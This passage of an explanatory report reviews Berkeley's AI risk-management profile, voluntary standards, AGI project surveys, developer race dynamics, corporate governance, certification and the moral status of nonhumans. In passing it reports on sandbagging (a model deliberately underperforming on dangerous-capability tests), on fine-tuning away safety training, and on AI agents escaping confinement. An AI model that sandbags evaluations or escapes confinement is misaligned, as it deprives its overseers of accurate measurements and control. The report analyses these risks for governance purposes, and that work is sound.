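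But one company might take "substantial" to mean a 10% chance and another 1%, and the threshold ought to depend on the size of the harm. A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths means 100 deaths on average, while a 1% chance of a million deaths means 10,000. Barrett and his co-authors recognized this in general terms, since they told developers to consider how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely, and suggested estimating possible deaths where that would help. They did not set a threshold, though, so the company that wants to release the model chooses it. Baum's advice to watch for warning signs also lacks a threshold.

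### Following one hazard through the profile

Suppose a developer is planning a model that might help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Under Map, the developer records this as a foreseeable misuse before training begins, rates it as potentially catastrophic, and sets a limit. The limit might be never to release a model that gives a novice much more help than a search engine would.

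Under Measure, a red team then tries to get that help out of the model. Barrett and colleagues cite Anthropic's experience that experts need to spend more than 100 hours with a model to understand what it can do in a field like this. The red team should test an early version and then the final one, because later training can introduce new abilities or weaknesses. If the developer plans to let people download the model, the team should also check whether outsiders could undo its safety training by training it further. A reassuring result may still be wrong, because a model might deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. If the team cannot measure the danger, it keeps the danger on a register of known risks and returns to it later.

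Manage covers what to do with the findings. During training, the developer should no more than roughly triple the computing power before stopping to test again. If a new model will use 27 times as much as the last one, the developer would increase it in three steps and test after each. It should then release the model gradually, first through a service it controls. It should publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, last if at all, because nobody can recall them once people have copied them. The developer should also consider an emergency shutdown procedure, such as a direct line to the data center's operator.

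Someone must still be able to refuse a launch, and the Govern function covers this. Barrett and his co-authors recommend the three lines of defense, an arrangement Schuett has written about. The research team manages the risks of its own work and answers to the chief executive. A risk team and the internal auditors report separately to the board, so the directors can learn of bad results from the weapon tests even if the chief executive would rather launch.

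These steps are sensible, and a company that followed them would probably catch many dangerous models. But the result depends on the limit set in the first step. If the tests show that the model gives a novice somewhat more help than a search engine does, the people deciding whether that is "much more" may have spent a fortune on training it, which would give them a reason to decide that it isn't.

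### Other standards and the law

Large developers have to deal with several sets of rules at once, so Berkeley published a companion document that matches the profile's guidance to ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk, and to the EU's AI Act. It also covers promises that AI companies had made to the White House and in the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A company can then do a piece of work once, such as testing for weapons risks, and use it as evidence under several sets of rules. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has similarly matched its own AI testing framework to NIST's profile for generative AI.

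Mappings go out of date quickly. Version 1.1 included the reporting duties in President Biden's executive order on AI, but the order was repealed on January 20, 2025, the same month the profile came out. Version 1.1 was also finished before the EU completed its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The profile's advice on testing and release remains usable, but a company could not rely on the profile alone to know its legal duties.

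### Influence and the problem of voluntary standards

It is hard to tell how much Barrett and his co-authors influenced NIST. NIST's sentence about stopping development is just what they would have wanted, and NIST published a generative AI profile in July 2024, two years after they had proposed one for general-purpose AI. But NIST had already mentioned catastrophic risks in a 2021 concept paper, and by 2024 it had plenty of other reasons to write about generative AI because of ChatGPT. NIST certainly influenced them, since version 1.1 includes long extracts from NIST's profile. The revised 2022 guidance contains slight evidence of their influence on NIST, a note for readers "referred to this document" for help with rating impacts under NIST's framework. Someone was apparently expected to refer readers to the guidance, but that falls far short of NIST adopting it.

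The same difficulty arises with developers. Barrett and colleagues took many of their recommendations from what leading companies were already doing. OpenAI, for example, listed possible misuses of GPT-2 and released it in stages in 2019. If OpenAI follows the profile on these points, it may just be continuing its existing practice. The profile could make more difference to a less careful company, but such a company is also the most likely to ignore it.

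The main objection to voluntary standards is that they bind nobody, and a developer racing its competitors has a reason to skip whatever slows it down. In 2022, Barrett and colleagues answered that such guidance is "soft law", which companies have reasons to follow anyway. An insurer or a court might treat compliance as a sign of reasonable care, as can happen with NIST's cybersecurity framework, and legislators can later make parts of the guidance compulsory.

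The argument from courts works well for ordinary harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the patient can sue, and the company will want to show that it tested for this. The argument is much weaker for the catastrophes that prompted the guidance. The damages could exceed everything the company owns, and after an AI takeover there might be no court to hear the case. A company that looks only at its legal exposure would take too little care over the worst outcomes.

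According to CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards*, Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke later urged American and European policymakers to require developers of advanced AI to follow appropriate standards, to ensure adequate testing before release, and to penalize developers who do not comply. This largely concedes the objection to voluntary standards. The remaining case for them is that somebody has to work out what a law should require, and trying the rules on willing companies first helps.

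The EU has since adopted a version of this combination. Developers have legal duties, and they can show that they meet them by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties by demanding information or access to a model, or by having a model recalled. This arrangement seems better than relying on goodwill, and it still allows a role for documents like the Berkeley profile. Certification, which Cihon, Schuett and Baum have studied, is another way to encourage developers to follow a standard.

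### The profile for AI agents

Barrett and colleagues left some of the most worrying subjects for later because good practice did not yet exist. One was how to measure a model's potential for recursive self-improvement, the central process in ASI-PATH. It was on their list for later work in both 2022 and 2025. Another was detailed guidance on AI agents, which they thought too new for much practical advice. In the meantime, they urged great caution and recommended keeping agents with hazardous abilities in closed environments with limited internet access.

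They had hoped to update the profile every year. In February 2026, about when the next update would have been due, the Berkeley center published a separate 67-page profile for AI agents. The center's AI Security Initiative held the launch, according to Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*. Charlotte Yuan and five of Barrett's co-authors on version 1.1 (Madkour, Newman, Raman, Jackson and Murphy) wrote the agent profile, according to PPC Land.

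OpenAI's agents escaped five months later, which supported the advice to confine them. But the advice did not include a way for a developer to know that the confinement would hold.

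## Studies of AI governance and ethics by de Neufville, Fitzgerald, Cihon and Owe

Barrett's Berkeley guidance covers how an individual developer can manage its own risks. In the same years, others at GCRI worked with outside co-authors to study who was trying to build AGI, why developers might race each other, and how other people could restrain them. They also asked whose interests an advanced AI ought to serve.

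### The surveys of AGI projects

Much of the earlier writing on the risks of AGI had not examined who was building it. Baum (2017) tried to list every active project in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) updated the list in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*.

They went through AGI journals and conference proceedings, earlier technical surveys and web search results. For the update, they added readers' suggestions and searches of the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted a project as active in 2020 if it had shown any public activity since 2018, even a blog post. They then read what each project had published and sorted the projects into categories. On safety, for example, "active" meant that a project had dedicated safety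 work, "moderate" that it acknowledged the problem without such work, and "dismissive" that its members thought the concerns were misguided.

| | Projects in the 2017 survey | Projects active in 2017, as recounted in 2020 | Projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| At least partly in private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At least partly in academia | 20 | 21 | 15 |
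| With military links | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |

Almost all of the increase in the total from 45 to 72 came from better searching. In the recount, 70 projects turned out to have been active in 2017. By 2020, 13 of them had stopped and 15 new ones had started. Better searching also explains most of the apparent boom in private companies.

Nine of the 72 projects had military links, mainly through grants for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw no sign of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. But they could rule out military links for only two projects and could not tell for the other 61. A secret program would also be unlikely to turn up in an English-language search of public documents.

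A quarter of the projects were active on safety, 12 were moderate and four were dismissive. The authors could not classify the other 38 and took their silence on safety as strong evidence of widespread neglect, though they allowed that some projects might work on it privately. They may have been right, but public statements can be a poor guide to a project's goals. Only three projects gave profit as a goal, for example, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies.

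Each project also counts equally in the totals, regardless of size. Thirty had about five full-time people or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

The survey's most serious weakness was its treatment of deep learning, the technique behind LLMs. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out deep-learning projects unless the people running them said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine individually and experts disagreed about whether the technique could lead to AGI. This was a reasonable choice in 2020, and they warned that the picture would change a lot if deep learning did lead to AGI. They included OpenAI and DeepMind, which openly aimed at AGI. They left out Google Brain, which they judged to be focused on narrow AI and which Google merged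 with DeepMind in 2023. They also searched Alibaba and Amazon carefully and found no AGI projects, but both companies now build LLMs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are still among the leading developers, alongside newer companies such as Anthropic, founded in 2021. The survey is now mostly useful as a record of the field just before LLMs came to dominate it.

Counting developers is useful partly because their number may affect the danger. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and others in which the risk rises when there are more projects and when they are closely matched. Fitzgerald's group was fairly hopeful that developers could avoid a dangerous race, because most projects were in the United States or allied countries, many shared staff or parent organizations, and six of the nine with a Chinese presence also had an American one.

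### Races between developers

De Neufville and Baum examined such races using the theory of collective action, which covers situations where a group's outcome depends on what many people do. They used this older social science to review the scattered writing on AI. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), de Neufville makes a basic distinction between situations where individual interests match those of the group and situations where they don't. They mostly match when developers want to agree on a common platform, since each gains from using what the others use. They diverge when somebody can gain by harming the group, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

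An example with invented numbers shows how a race can become a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies each decide whether to be careful or to rush. The first to finish wins a prize worth 100. Two companies working at the same speed have an equal chance of winning, while a company that rushes always beats a careful one. But a rushed AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, which costs each company 100 and leaves no prize. These are the average results:

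| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −20, B gets 60 |
| A rushes | A gets 60, B gets −20 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

If A rushes alone, for instance, it gets 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. A does better by rushing whether B is careful (60 instead of 50) or rushes (20 instead of −20), and B is in the same position. So both rush and get 20 each, when they could have had 50. The table also leaves out everyone else, who would suffer in a catastrophe but have no part in the decision.

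Cooperation can become easier if the technology is more dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe is 30%, a company that rushes alone gets only 40, so it prefers to be careful if its rival is careful too. But if it expects the rival to rush, it still does better by rushing (5 instead of −30). The companies now want largely the same outcome, but each has to trust the other to be careful. The experts' disagreement about takeover risk therefore matters more, because a company that believes the lower figure will rush anyway.

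De Neufville and Baum described three types of solution: government regulation, private markets and self-organization within a community. They concluded that none of these was likely to work for every problem and recommended a mixture.

In the example, a government could impose a fine of 50 on any company that rushes, which would make being careful the better choice whatever its rival did. But if inspectors catch only half the offenders, the average fine is 25, and each company is better off being careful only if its rival is careful too. Each must then trust the other again. A fine also does little about a rival in a country that does not impose one.

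De Neufville notes that markets work best for goods that sellers can withhold from people who don't pay and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A software subscription is one example. A company would struggle to sell protection from an AI catastrophe, because people who paid nothing would be as safe as those who paid.

Developers could also organize themselves, for instance by agreeing to test their models before release. Small groups are often better at this when their members can monitor each other. The small number of developers at the forefront of AI should help, but it is hard to see what the others could do if one refused to join.

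The number of people who have to act also matters. One laboratory can invent a better safety method and give it to everybody, but avoiding a takeover catastrophe might require every developer to contain its most dangerous systems. The main weakness of de Neufville and Baum's work is that it classifies such problems without designing an institution to solve one. De Neufville acknowledged that much of this design work remained. He also pointed out that races are not always bad, since they can bring useful AI sooner.

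### Who can influence a company

Most of the projects in the 2020 survey were in companies. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) asked who could get a company to use AI for the public's benefit. It considered nine types of actor. Managers, workers and investors act from inside the company. Corporate partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments act from outside. Cihon, Schuett and Baum gathered cases, relying heavily on news reports, and sorted them by who had done what.

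In one case, several types of actor put pressure on Google at once. In 2018 somebody, probably a Google worker, told the news site Gizmodo that the company was helping with Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to classify the content of drone video. More than 3,000 employees then signed an open letter against the work. The press covered the protest, and Google's managers announced that the company would leave the project and publish principles for future defense work. Cihon and his co-authors suggest that a leak like this makes it easier for other workers to speak out, because they don't have to make the story public themselves.

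The same method failed at Amazon that year. About 6,000 employees, roughly twice as many as at Google, asked the company to stop using AI for oil extraction. Shareholders proposed a resolution demanding the same, but management continued the work. Cihon, Schuett and Baum argue that AI workers have power because they are hard to replace, and that they could lose it if the labor market changes. That is probably true, but it does not explain why Google gave in and Amazon did not.

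Amazon's sale of facial recognition software to the police is even harder to interpret. The company kept selling it despite a campaign by the American Civil Liberties Union, a letter from hundreds of employees and two shareholder resolutions. It stopped in 2020, after mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd and shortly after IBM announced that it would stop. The civil liberties campaign may have made that decision more likely, as the authors suggest, but Amazon might also have stopped without it.

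The authors say they did not assess whether any of these actions was feasible or desirable, which limits the paper's use as a guide. For example, shareholders can replace a company's board, but the founders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, held most of the votes. An investor proposal for a board committee on societal risk failed partly because the founders did not support it. The cases also mostly concern products already in use, which journalists and protesters can see. Outsiders have much less influence over early research, and some of the worst risks could arise before a company releases anything.

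### Certification

Customers and regulators can't reward careful companies unless they can tell which ones are careful. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) considered certification as a remedy. A certifier confirms that a product, process, person or organization meets certain criteria, usually after an independent assessment. The paper applied management research on certification in other industries to existing and proposed AI certification programs.

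Outsiders lack two kinds of information. The first can be learned only from many observations. A person denied a loan by a bank's software cannot tell whether the software is biased, but an assessor with thousands of its decisions can. The second cannot be observed from outside at all, such as how thoroughly a company tested its system before release. The paper calls these facts "Potemkin attributes", and an assessor needs inside information to check them.

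Certification can go wrong in two ways. A company may get the certificate without meeting the criteria, which allows "ethics washing", or claiming principles it does not follow. To guard against this, Cihon and colleagues recommend continuous assessment by qualified outsiders who collect their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing. A company may also meet the criteria in full without achieving their purpose. For instance, a rule that requires a particular set of training data may hold companies back once better data exist. To reduce this risk, Cihon and colleagues recommend consulting a wide range of people about the criteria and relying less on rigid rules.

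Some evidence suggests that certification can work. Studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that companies with those practices had better environmental results. But well-run companies may be more likely to apply, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to certification.

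In *AI Certification*, its summary of the paper, GCRI suggests that certification could build trust among rival developers. In the race example, this would help if the chance of catastrophe were 30%, because each company would be careful if it knew the other was. At 20%, each company would rush even if it knew its rival was being careful, unless customers or governments punished companies without a certificate.

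The main weakness of certification was that nobody had good ways to test for much of what a certificate should cover. Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2021 that methods for checking fairness, safety and security in general were still under development. A certifier could confirm that a company had followed the Berkeley profile, but not that the profile's tests would catch every dangerous model. The 2021 paper recommended emphasizing criteria that would stay useful as the technology changed, such as ethics training for developers. Training is easy to check, but a company could train all its developers and still build a dangerous system, which is the second kind of failure the paper warned about.

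### Nonhumans and society's values

Cihon, Schuett and Baum deliberately left "the public interest" largely undefined. Owe and Baum's *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) criticizes AI ethics for what Baum describes as "widespread neglect of the status of nonhumans". In February 2022, Baum presented the argument at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, in a seminar that GCRI lists as "Nonhuman-compatible AI".

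The 2020 survey gives a rough idea of how AGI developers, as opposed to ethicists, saw the matter. Thirty-eight projects stated a goal of benefiting humanity. Three mentioned animal welfare and three mentioned ecosystems, but two of these mentioned both, so only four projects mentioned either. One of the four was the Human Brain Project, whose members hoped simulated brains would reduce animal experiments.

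Owe and Baum are concerned with intrinsic value, the value something has for its own sake. A forest is useful to people because it stores carbon and supplies timber. If it also has intrinsic value, destroying it is bad even when nobody needs it. Which things have intrinsic value could affect what an AI does. Suppose a company asks an AI to produce eggs as cheaply as possible for people who don't care how hens live. If only people matter, the AI has no reason to give the hens more space, but if hens have intrinsic value too, their suffering counts against the cheapest plan.

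In *Nonhuman Value* (2022), Owe, Baum and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh surveyed the many ways natural and artificial nonhumans might have intrinsic value. The reasons for valuing one thing do not always apply to another. A hen may matter because it can suffer, but a forest cannot, so anyone who values a forest for its own sake needs a different reason. Valuing animals can also conflict with valuing forests, as when deer are eating a rare forest and the only practical way to save it is to shoot them. Among artificial things, AI systems are an obvious candidate for intrinsic value. Five projects in the 2020 survey had what Fitzgerald and colleagues called transhumanist goals, which could include benefiting the AGI itself.

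In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Baum criticized proposals to build an AI that follows society's combined ethical views, which might seem to avoid these arguments. He argued that someone first has to define society, which is itself a difficult ethical question.

An AI could decide whether to dam a river by asking 100 townspeople to rate the plan from 0 to 10 and building the dam if the average is above 5. If 60 people give it 7 and 40 give it 3, the average is 5.4 and the AI builds the dam. If the AI also asks 50 villagers downstream, who each give it 1, the average falls to 3.9 and the AI does not build it. The designer decides the outcome by choosing whom to ask. In both cases, the interests of the fish count only if the people asked care about them.

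In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2025), Baum also raised the concern that people could manipulate such an AI much as they manipulate voting schemes in a democracy. In the example, the town's forty opponents could pretend to hate the plan and give it 0 instead of 3. This would lower the average to 4.2 and defeat the dam, even though no one had changed their mind.

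Those who favor human-centered AI have a serious objection to Owe and Baum. Nobody yet knows how to keep a very powerful AI from harming people, and an AI that values animals or ecosystems for their own sake would have an extra reason to harm them. Insects vastly outnumber people, so even a tiny weight for each insect could add up to more than the weight given to all of humanity. A human-centered AI could still protect nature, because people depend on it and many love it.

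Part of this objection has a good answer, since something can have intrinsic value without its value adding up in this way, and designers can forbid an AI to harm people whatever the benefit to others. Nonhumans also can't safely rely on human affection, as the hens in the egg example show.

Baum has long looked for common ground between human-centered and ecosystem-centered values. In 2014 he gave a talk in Tokyo on how they converge on reducing global catastrophic risk. Both clearly favor preventing nuclear war, which would be terrible for people and wildlife alike. The agreement is less secure with AI, since some wild species might do better after an AI takeover that killed only people.

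In *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2026), Baum sketched a compromise for a distant future in which humanity can remake the cosmos. People would keep Earth and its surroundings roughly as they are and change the rest in some morally desirable way. This would protect humans and nature on Earth from whatever an ethical theory might recommend elsewhere. It would not help the hens, because their conflict with people is part of how things are on Earth now.

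Someone would still have to decide how much nonhumans count. If the public decides, nonhumans depend on the goodwill of voters. If Baum and Owe persuade developers to give nonhumans more weight than the public would, a few insiders will have overruled the public. Baum now regards excluding citizens from decisions as one of his own profession's failings.
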